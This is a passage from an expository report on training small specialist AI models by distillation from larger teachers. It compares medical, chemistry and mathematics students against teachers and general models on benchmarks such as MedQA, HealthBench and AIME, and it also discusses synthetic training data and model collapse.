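| Student | Check on the answers | Who made the attempts being checked | Compared with the teacher |
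|---|---|---|---|
| Ether0, open problems | Code or a predictive model | Mostly the student | Far ahead on many tasks |
| Ether0, multiple choice | Measured results | Mostly the student | 25 against 24 out of 75 |
| Baral and colleagues | Answer key | The teacher | 73.1% against 94.0% on MATH-500 |

The better explanation is that a student can outperform its teacher when the verifier scores the student's own attempts. Rejection sampling leaves only problems the teacher could already solve, but with reinforcement learning the student can find solutions its teacher never wrote. The medical student models described earlier also fit this explanation, since m1 learned from correct traces and performed well below DeepSeek-R1.

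Training a student model against a check has two limits. The student must sometimes succeed to have anything to learn from, and a teacher's traces may be the quickest way to get it started. The check must also test what people want, which is easier for a proof than for a drug. For example, Ether0 could become very good at raising the solubility that another model predicts without producing molecules that dissolve better in water.

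Biologists face the same difficulty. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) cites rbio1, a project that uses models of biology as "soft verifiers" for a language model. If those models are wrong about how a cell responds to a drug, the language model will learn the same error, and only an experiment will reveal it.

AstroSage doesn't fit neatly into either group. No program checked its answers, yet it matched much larger models, because its knowledge came from papers and the teacher only had to rewrite them as questions and answers. The student was also trained on the papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the rewritten questions. But for factual knowledge, good source texts may matter more than a strong teacher.

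There is less evidence that students inherit a teacher's errors when nobody can check the answers. Such inheritance is very plausible, and the medical audits show that bad reasoning can survive training, but none of these studies traced a particular mistake in chemistry or astronomy from teacher to student.

### Known answers and new findings

Almost all of these scores measure how well a model reproduces something people already knew. The astronomy questions came from published reviews, the reaction products from chemists' records and the mathematics problems from competitions with answer keys.

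Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs are certain, unlike the other results. Some of the formal proofs may be new, but people had already solved the competition problems behind them. Ether0 comes closest to scientific discovery, because many of its problems can be answered with molecules that nobody has made. Narayanan and colleagues didn't synthesize any of its designs, so it is still unknown whether the molecules would work as intended.

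## Comparisons of specialists with current general models

A hospital choosing a specialist model will usually compare it with the general models it could use instead, not with the specialist's teacher. In 2026, the best small medical models score within a few points of leading general models on licensing exams and match or beat them on some kinds of medical images. The best general models are still about 10 points ahead on difficult published cases and on requests from doctors.

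### MedGemma

Developers of small medical models often compare them with Google's MedGemma. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the first version came in sizes of 4 and 27 billion parameters, both built on the general model Gemma 3. The MedGemma models learned from the answers and token probabilities of a teacher model, which the report describes only as a large instruction-tuned model. The teacher answered questions from seven public medical collections and wrote about 200,000 new questions, each modelled on five existing ones.

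MedGemma's knowledge of images came mostly from hospitals. Google trained its image-processing part on more than 33 million medical images with accompanying text, most of them pieces of tissue slides. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 added CT and MRI scans. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* compares it with Qwen3 VL, an untuned general model of the same size, and with two much larger general models from Google. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

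| Task | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam (MedQA) | 69.1 | 76.8 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Expert questions (MedXpertQA, text) | 16.4 | 17.5 | 67.7 | 78.2 |
| Questions about hospital notes | 80.4 | 90.6 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 76.8 | 41.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Tissue samples | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.3 | 59.1 |
| MRI scans | 64.7 | 49.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
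| CT scans | 61.1 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Skin conditions | 73.5 | 68.0 | 79.5 | 84.0 |

MedGemma 1.5 does best where it trained on large collections of labelled images. The eye, CT and MRI tests use other images from the collections it trained on, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with how each collection is labelled. It does much worse when a question combines images with a difficult clinical problem. On the full MedXpertQA, which includes such questions, it scored 26.4 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4.

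The conditions weren't quite equal either. Google adjusted the prompts by hand to suit MedGemma 1.5 and reports that changing a prompt sometimes had a large effect. The hand-tuning could easily explain a gap of one or two points, such as the one on CT scans, but not a gap of 60 points on expert questions.

### Extraction from records

Extraction means finding facts in a document and putting them in a fixed form, such as copying every test, value and unit from a laboratory report into a table. It should suit small models, because the answer is already in the document. In 2023, Gu and colleagues trained a small model on labels from GPT-3.5 to find adverse drug events in medical papers, and the small model outperformed GPT-3.5.

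The newer results for laboratory reports are mixed. Google scored them by F1, which combines the share of values a model found with the share of its answers that were right. On one collection of hospital reports, medical training raised the score from 84 for Gemma 3 4B to 91 for MedGemma 1.5, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 93. On a second collection, MedGemma 1.5 scored 71 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90, and on synthetic American reports the scores were 64 and 81. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had no medical training, beat MedGemma 1.5 on three of the four collections. A hospital with the hardware for a larger general model might therefore get better results from it than from a small specialist.

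Small students also do fairly well at answering questions about long documents. *MedPsy* reports that its 4-billion-parameter student scored 85.5 and 87.5 per cent on two sets of questions about clinical documents of more than 5,000 words. MedGemma 27B scored 82.8 and 80.2. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a separate evaluation of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, found that large open models averaged about 87 per cent on the same test. The two projects used different prompts, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

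### Exams without the answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models the same prompts and 3,076 questions from four medical tests. The specialist MedGemma 27B got 84.7 per cent right overall, while the best general model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, got 88.3 per cent. On that evidence, a hospital would lose little accuracy by choosing the specialist.

They then removed the answer options from 2,576 of the questions and had another language model check the written answers against the key. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The published figures imply the following scores for three of the models:

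| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 66 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86 | 49 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 | 50 |

MedGemma went from about 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna to 17 behind, and it lost its lead over a small general model. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the answer options. That is plausible for MedGemma, since much of its text training data came from multiple-choice exams. But on MedBullets alone, two general models lost more than either version of MedGemma did.

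The MedGemma scores are also questionable. A third-party service ran both versions, and its MedGemma 4B scored 85.6 per cent on MedQA, while Google reports 64.4 per cent for the same model. The 21-point gap is too large to attribute confidently to differences in prompts, so the service may not have run the standard model.

The broader result holds without MedGemma. Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points when the answer options were shown and 13.4 points when they weren't, and the gap grew in all six pairs. Multiple-choice exams therefore understate how far small models trail large ones when a doctor asks an open question.

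### HealthBench and consultations

HealthBench, from OpenAI, tests how well a model replies in a conversation about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion carries a weight, which is negative for things a reply shouldn't do. A language model decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

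Suppose a woman describes her father's low sodium and asks what to do. A reply might earn 10 points for sending him to hospital, 6 for asking when the confusion began and 4 for mentioning his adrenal glands, but lose 8 for advising her to raise his sodium quickly at home. A reply that sends him to hospital and mentions his adrenal glands but also gives the dangerous advice scores (10 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 30 per cent.

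HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the most difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional is newer and contains 525 conversations that doctors wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. About a third of those 525 are deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

The strongest small specialist in these comparisons is KMed-31B, a 31-billion-parameter model that the Korean company NAVER built from Gemma 4, the successor to MedGemma's base. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), NAVER trained separate experts for exam questions, diagnosis and consultations, then distilled them into one student model. It trained the consultation expert on 50,000 answers from Kimi-K3, a general model, and then with reinforcement learning. NAVER ran all the models below on the same questions with reasoning switched on, and used the same grader for HealthBench.

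| Test | KMed-31B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 51.5 | 23.8 | 42.3 | 36.1 | 23.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.2 | 42.0 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| Published cases (JAMA) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Specialist board exams | 79.8 | 79.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 58.6 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 59.5 | 71.3 |
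| MedQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

KMed-31B has the highest score on HealthBench Hard, but it is 10 points behind Claude Opus 5 on requests from clinicians and about 10 points behind all three general models on published cases. Its scores on the last four tests are almost identical to those of its base model, Gemma 4, so its ability to diagnose cases and recall facts came from Gemma 4 and hardly changed with medical training. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a new base model of the same size on only about 5.4 trillion tokens.

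The model's handling of conversations changed most. In the version without reasoning, the score for taking account of the patient's situation rose from 9.0 to 36.2, while the accuracy score rose from 34.9 to 44.0. NAVER had trained the model on simulated conversations in which the user held back some details, and on answers that asked for them. In the sodium case, asking for the missing adrenal test is an improvement, but a model can learn to do that without learning much more medicine.

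Longer replies also tend to meet more criteria. When NAVER trained its consultation expert with a separate reward for every criterion, the expert's replies were about twice as long as when it was trained with a single overall rating. Its score on HealthBench Hard was higher (56.2 versus 50.5), but its length-adjusted score was much lower (3.8 versus 31.9). NAVER therefore used the overall rating. Even so, it reports that adjusting for length changes the order of the models on HealthBench Hard, so KMed-31B's lead over Claude Opus 5 isn't strong evidence that KMed-31B gives better advice.

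HealthBench scores also depend on which model grades the replies. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gave one set of replies to 500 HealthBench conversations 24.7 per cent, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the same replies 42.0. The 4-billion-parameter MedPsy scored 58.0, 48.3 or 28.7 on HealthBench Hard, depending on which of three models graded it. All three graders ranked the five models tested in the same order, with MedPsy ahead of MedGemma 27B. HealthBench can therefore rank models that share a grader, but MedPsy's 58.0 doesn't show that it is better than KMed-31B.

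Several other specialist models improved at consultations but did badly on exams. Shanzhi-M1, with 32 billion parameters, reportedly scored 44.7 on HealthBench Hard, but only 19.3 per cent on MedXpertQA in NAVER's test. NAVER saw a similar trade-off when it fine-tuned Gemma 4 on consultations, so it trained separate experts. A hospital that looks at only one kind of test could easily choose a model that does badly on the other.

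The result also depends on which general model the specialist is compared with. Warner and colleagues ranked models by win rate, meaning how often each outscored the others. On open-ended tasks, the 32-billion-parameter specialist Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.476, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.471 but well below GPT-5.2's 0.639. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on tasks with checkable answers. Google's general models also had the lowest HealthBench scores of the three companies' models in NAVER's comparison, so a claim that a small specialist "beats a frontier model" at consultations may mean only that it beats Gemini.

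None of these tests requires a model to combine findings from several sciences, as a drug researcher might. The large gap on MedXpertQA's mixed questions suggests that small specialists would do poorly at this, but the evidence is indirect.

### Whether medical training is worth it

In 2024, Jeong and colleagues argued that adapting general models to medicine improved them little. Newer comparisons mostly contradict this. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* compares 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to their base models on eight exams. Twelve scored higher, by 4 to 19 per cent of the base model's average score. The other scored lower, apparently because of a fault in its published weights. Warner and colleagues also found that recent medical models did better than their base models on nearly every benchmark.

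But a better base model can raise scores more than medical training does. In the same comparison of small models, the best specialist, BioMed-R1, averaged 61.3 per cent, up from 51.5 for its base, Llama 3.1 8B. The newer Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0 with no medical training, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 62.5. The specialists kept an advantage on rare diseases, where the best of them scored 83.9 and Qwen3-8B scored 77.8. As with other exam scores, some of these differences may exist because the models had already seen some of the questions.

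Medical training can also improve a newer base model. MedPsy's 4-billion-parameter student started from a Qwen3 model that averaged 63.1 per cent on seven exams. Training raised the average to 70.5 per cent, about the same as MedGemma 27B's 70.0, and closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the teacher model, Baichuan-M3.

The KMed-31B results suggest that the benefit of specialist training depends on what the base model already does well. The base model, Gemma 4, was strong on exams and gained almost nothing there, but it was weak at consultations and improved a lot. So Jeong and colleagues' claim is wrong as a general rule, but it may still hold for exam knowledge in a strong base model.

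### Evidence from hospitals

These comparisons used test questions instead of patients. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* acknowledges that its results don't show how the model would perform in patient care, and *MedPsy* calls for prospective testing and regulatory clearance before clinical use. Neither paper describes a hospital trial. Google says developers should fine-tune MedGemma 1.5 for a particular clinical use before deploying it.

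The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a Google system for diagnostic conversations. Specialist doctors rated AMIE above 20 primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. But the patients were simulated and AMIE isn't a small distilled model, so the trial is weak evidence on whether a small specialist model would help on a ward. Eleven doctors reviewed the small student model from Ferrazzi and colleagues, but they marked its answers to exam questions.

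Hospitals may still choose a weaker model for practical reasons. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that patient data generally can't leave an institution's control, which rules out many commercial services. MedPsy's 4-billion-parameter student can run on a laptop with about 4.3 gigabytes of memory and typically answers in 9 seconds. For a hospital that must keep patient data under its control, the useful comparison is with the best general model it can run itself, which is much easier to beat than Claude Opus 5.

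A small model isn't always cheaper. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, a thousand correct multiple-choice answers cost $7.69 from the hosted MedGemma 27B and $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large general model with only 13 billion active parameters, cost $0.32. Large services spread their costs over many customers, while a hospital running its own model needs a steady flow of questions to justify the hardware.

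### A moving comparison

A specialist model's weights don't change after training, so newer general models can overtake it even if its test scores stay the same. This has already happened to MedGemma 27B. With reasoning off, it scored 63.3 per cent on published cases and 57.7 per cent on specialist board exams in NAVER's tests. Gemma 4, which is similar in size and has no added medical training, scored 75.9 and 75.5 per cent. A hospital choosing a model today has better options than MedGemma, even though MedGemma is as useful to a doctor as when Google released it.

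This change is hard to see in scores on easy exams. By 2026 a general model with 9 billion parameters scored 91.9 per cent on MedQA, well above Meerkat's best score two years earlier, and the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored 94.7 per cent. Scores can't rise much above that, partly because some MedQA questions refer to pictures that the test doesn't include. Two models with almost the same MedQA score can be 10 points apart on published cases.

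Developers can also make a specialist look current by comparing it with old models. According to a summary of *Meissa* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), its 4-billion-parameter, tool-using medical model matched or beat agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 10 of 16 settings. Both of these models date from 2024. The result shows that a small model can now do what much larger ones did two years earlier, which may be enough for many tasks, but it doesn't show how far the model trails today's general models.

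Epoch AI has estimated a similar delay for models that anyone can download. In an analysis dated May 2026 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), Edwards and Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says it has widened slightly since October 2025.

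Four months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, although outside companies that run open models badly may make them look worse than they are. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

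In medicine, which the index doesn't measure, the gap depends heavily on the test. In NAVER's comparison, three open general models with 397 billion to a trillion parameters were less than 2 points behind Claude Opus 5 on MedQA. On HealthBench Professional they were 16 to 23 points behind, and all three scored below KMed-31B.

Those three models are far too large for most hospitals to run, and so, probably, are many of the open models that Epoch AI's estimate is based on. By that estimate, the best teacher that a specialist's developers can download is roughly four months behind the frontier. The student will usually be further behind, because training rarely transfers all of the teacher's knowledge and because general models keep improving while the developers train and test the student.

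## Experiments and records that show how much a specialist needs its teacher

Most of the specialists in these comparisons learned from a larger model, but that doesn't prove they needed to. A better test is to train a similar model without the teacher, or with a weaker one, and see how much worse it performs. The drop is close to zero on medical exams. In competition mathematics it was large in early 2025, but later results are mixed. Most of these experiments start from base models whose training text had already been processed by larger models, so they only partly test how well a specialist can do without a teacher.

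### AlphaMed and the answer key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained a medical model called AlphaMed by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any traces from a teacher. They started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. The model answered each exam question eight times. Its only reward was a score of 1 for each answer that ended with the right option in the required format, and 0 for any other answer.

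The 19,178 training questions combined all of MedQA's training set with about 9,000 questions from MedMCQA. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try every question five times and sorted the questions into six levels by how many times it answered correctly. They took equal numbers of MedMCQA questions from each level. Training used 300 steps of 64 questions, so the model saw each question about once and made about 154,000 attempts in total. At 1,000 tokens an attempt, training the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 10^19 FLOP, a third of what the kidney doctors used to fine-tune their student.

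The table compares AlphaMed with two students that learned from a teacher's traces. HuatuoGPT-o1 has the same base model as AlphaMed, and m1 has a Qwen2.5 base.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (%) | m1 7B (%) | AlphaMed 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 58.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
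| GPQA, medical part | 42.7 | 55.4 | 53.1 | 58.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 22.1 |

AlphaMed comes first on all six, but it leads m1 on MedQA by about five questions out of 1,273. The safer conclusion is that the model without a teacher did as well as the distilled ones, not better. The three projects also trained on different sets of questions, so the comparison isn't controlled.

In a smaller but at least equally informative experiment, reinforcement learning on only 1,200 MedQA questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA. Even a model trained only on questions that Llama already got right every time beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. The model can't have learned much medicine from questions it could already answer. More likely, it learned to use what it knew by working through the options before choosing one. Liu and colleagues also suggest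 that a test may not measure reasoning very well if practice on easy questions is enough to raise the score.

The examiners who wrote the MedQA questions did part of the work that a teacher would otherwise have done. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of these questions from 1,200 to 2,400, the average over the six tests rose from 59.0 to 59.9. Doubling the number of PubMedQA questions, which a program had generated from research abstracts, didn't help (55.7 before, 55.6 after). A field without many carefully written questions would probably gain less from this method.

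Liu and colleagues tested AlphaMed only on multiple-choice questions, so their results also leave open the parts of medicine that have no answer key. They say that the field lacks good tests of open-ended questions. The training reward doesn't assess the model's reasoning. The method also didn't bring an old base model up to the level of a newer one. The 70-billion-parameter AlphaMed scored 32.6 per cent on MedXpertQA, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. In NAVER's 2026 tests, Gemma 4 scored 58.6 per cent with less than half as many parameters and no added medical training.

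### DeepSeek's test on the same base model

The best-known experiment in mathematics supports using a teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with six small students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. AIME in the table below is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

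| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did far worse on science questions. This is what one would expect if students learn a way of working from traces much more easily than they learn facts. The science result is more relevant for a medical or chemical specialist, which needs both the way of working and the facts.

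DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. As a starting point, the first column below gives scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) for the ordinary chat version of the same model, which doesn't reason at length.

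| Test | Chat version (%) | Reinforcement learning, no teacher (%) | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.5 | 55.0 | 62.1 |

DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on this kind of reinforcement learning need enormous computation and may still not match distillation. It had earlier tried even smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they got no better at AIME and started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer.

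In the same paper, however, Qwen2-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for its ordinary chat version. So reinforcement learning can work with 7 billion parameters, and the other small models' failures probably had more to do with how little mathematics they had learned than with their size.

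### What later comparisons found

Later work confirmed that a model can learn from very few traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used the same 32-billion-parameter base and only 920 traces, one for each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023. It argues that distillation on so small a set can outperform reinforcement learning without a teacher, and attributes this to a more flexible style of reasoning.

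The Qwen3 developers' comparison, in which distillation beat reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, is often cited for the same conclusion but supports a narrower one. Both runs began from an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on a teacher's text, so neither shows how a model without a teacher would perform. The compute figures also cover only this last stage and leave out the training of the teacher.

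The *Qwen3 Technical Report* adds that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all, while reinforcement learning did not. Given 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the student solved 27 (90.0 per cent) before either treatment, 27 after reinforcement learning and 28 (93.3 per cent) after distillation. The AIME 2025 figures also differ by a single problem. Two extra problems are hardly evidence for the claim, though it is plausible, since a student can't be rewarded for an answer it never produces.

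*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. It compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B on three reasoning tests. The better of the two trained by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6 per cent, and DeepSeek's distilled student averaged 91.4. The other reinforcement-learning model averaged 85.1, probably because its training problems were too easy.

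These results conflict less than they seem to. Scores on the 2026 tests average above 90 per cent, so those tests are much easier than AIME, and DeepSeek's gap was under 3 points on MATH-500, which is also easier. Reinforcement learning can now replace a teacher on problems of that difficulty if the developers have hard enough practice questions. None of these papers shows a model trained without a teacher catching up with a taught model of the same size on competition problems.

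### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

A developer who uses a teacher may not need the strongest one. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning traces. In each experiment, they changed one choice, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

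QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although it is the weaker model. When the examples were mathematics problems, QwQ-32B's student averaged 44.2 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 41.6. With programming problems, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions.

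The experiment doesn't show why, but QwQ-32B belongs to the student's own model family, so its style may have been easier to copy. A weaker teacher isn't always better, though. Students of a third model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30 per cent, and in Jiang and colleagues' medical audit the weaker teacher produced the smaller gain in accuracy.

Although QwQ-32B is the "weaker" model, its base model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only slightly less than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and well over a cap of 10^24. The result therefore shows that developers don't need the top-ranked model as a teacher, but not that a teacher trained under the cap would be good enough.

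The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between two good teachers. Students trained on the best source of programming questions averaged 17 points higher than those trained on the worst. Guha and colleagues also found that asking the teacher for 16 different answers to each question worked about as well as collecting many more questions. A group that expects to lose its teacher could therefore build a large archive from a modest set of good questions. Discarding doubtful answers gave no clear benefit in any of the three subjects.

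"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" describes OpenThinker3-7B, a student trained on 1.2 million examples using the paper's best recipe, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. It averaged 55.3 per cent on twelve tests, 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Part of that lead may come from how the tests were run. The paper lists DeepSeek's student at 33.2 per cent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reports 49.1. With DeepSeek's figure, OpenThinker3-7B's lead on that test shrinks from 20 points to fewer than 5.

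### Larger models in the base model's training text

AlphaMed and DeepSeek's teacherless model both started from a base that another company had trained. Those companies used larger models too.

The base model in DeepSeek's experiment came from the Qwen2.5 family. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), two 72-billion-parameter models of the previous generation generated synthetic text for its pretraining, particularly in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Earlier Qwen models also scored the training text for quality and balanced its subjects. Qwen2-72B, the general-purpose model of the two that generated text, was trained on 7 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The "teacherless" 32-billion-parameter model had therefore already trained on text from a model more than twice its size. The bases of m1 and OpenThinker3-7B come from the same family.

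The next generation, Qwen3, relied even more on earlier models. One Qwen2.5 model extracted text from scanned documents and another cleaned it up, yielding trillions of tokens. General, mathematical and programming models from the Qwen2.5 family wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The developers then distilled Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship into the smaller Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B had therefore learned from larger models at two stages before any hospital could download it.

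Generating training data can take substantial compute. A 72-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or about 8 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain Qwen3-8B. Writing three trillion tokens would take a quarter, the same proportion Epoch AI estimated for phi-4.

Hugging Face notes that Google's Gemma 3, the base of MedGemma, also learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher, and infers that Gemma 4 did too. KMed-31B got nearly all of its exam ability from Gemma 4, so some of that ability probably came from a larger Google model.

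A developer who avoids synthetic data may still train on a teacher's output. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3's base on ordinary web pages and electronic books, and noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B served partly as a control for this. It came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data can't have included such models' long traces, though it could have included ordinary answers by GPT-4.

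It is hard to say how much all this contributes. Much of the synthetic text is reworded rather than new. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the American company Arcee trained its Trinity models using a collection that included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web text. The facts in the rephrased text come from the web, so the model rewriting them has to be fluent more than brilliant, much as with AstroSage's questions. An old teacher could keep doing that job for a long time.

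### Larger models as question writers, cleaners and graders

Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, describes the rest of the pipeline in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026). Developers use a strong model as what he calls a data engine, which completes instructions, picks the better of two answers, or checks answers during reinforcement learning. He says that the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that NVIDIA's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones.

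In Lambert's best example, a developer pays for a few outputs from a GPT model and uses them to train a small program, such as Ai2's olmOCR, that turns PDF files into clean text. The program then processes a huge number of documents, and somebody trains a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT but doesn't answer. By the definition of teacher dependence used here, the new model depends on GPT slightly and indirectly, more for the layout of its text than for its knowledge.

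*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, says that most distillation is unglamorous work in which a model uses many tokens to refine existing data into a few good ones. Medical developers have also used general models to write whole consultations. The original HuatuoGPT, for example, was trained on medical dialogues distilled from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT shaped both the patients' questions and the doctor's replies.

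The table lists where another model was used to make three specialists: m1, the chemistry model ether0, and OpenThinker3-7B, which specialises in mathematics, programming and science.

| Stage | m1 (7B) | ether0 (24B) | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's text | 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models wrote some of it | Taken as released (Mistral Small) | 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 models wrote some of it |
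| Questions | From exams and research collections | Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded three-quarters of those in the last round | Language models wrote the mathematics questions and extracted chemistry ones from textbooks |
| Choice of questions | General models with 7 and 32 billion parameters removed easy ones | The student's own results | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked hard ones |
| Traces | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 for the first 14,021, then copies of the student | QwQ-32B |
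| Check on reasoning | None | A language model rated relevance, and GPT-4.1 removed bad traces | None |
| Check on answers | Exam key | Programs and predictive models | None |

Each of the three projects had more than one teacher. Without DeepSeek-R1, Huang and colleagues would still have had a base model shaped by a larger one. But some of the teachers' contributions would be much harder to replace than others. Small models can remove or reword easy questions, and developers can pay people to write new ones. For the reasoning traces, all three projects used one of the strongest open reasoning models of the time. AlphaMed is the main evidence that a medical developer could do without such traces.

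Records of this kind are also incomplete. *Beyond Distillation* names GPT-4o as the source of HuatuoGPT-o1's traces in one passage and OpenAI's o1 in another. A regulator who wanted to know how much a specialist depended on models above a cap would often have to piece the answer together from several companies' papers.

### Can students teach the next generation?

If a cap stops new frontier models, today's student models may eventually have to serve as teachers. The standard objection is that this would lead to *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports experiments with chains of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and after several generations the text became repetitive and then meaningless.

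A rare kidney disorder can disappear from the training data when each model is trained on cases written by the previous one. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has the disorder, and each model writes 1,000 cases for its successor. The chance that none of the first model's cases includes the disorder is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. A successor trained on no cases of the disorder won't write any either, so the loss is permanent. If the disorder survives, its frequency still drifts at random from one generation to the next, and it will vanish in a long enough chain.

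Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody has to throw the old data away. They worked out the case of linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let e be the error of the first model, trained on real data. If each later model trains only on its predecessor's output, each adds a fresh error of the same size, and after n generations

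error = n × e

If each model instead trains on the real data plus everything generated so far, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

error = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum stays below 1.65 for any number of generations. After ten generations, the error is 10e in the first case and about 1.55e in the second. Their experiments with small language models and other generators showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

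This is fairly reassuring for a specialist, since a hospital can easily keep its confirmed cases and its first teacher's traces. But it only shows how to avoid getting worse. In the regression example, the tenth model is still less accurate than the first. To improve, a model needs something the earlier models didn't have.

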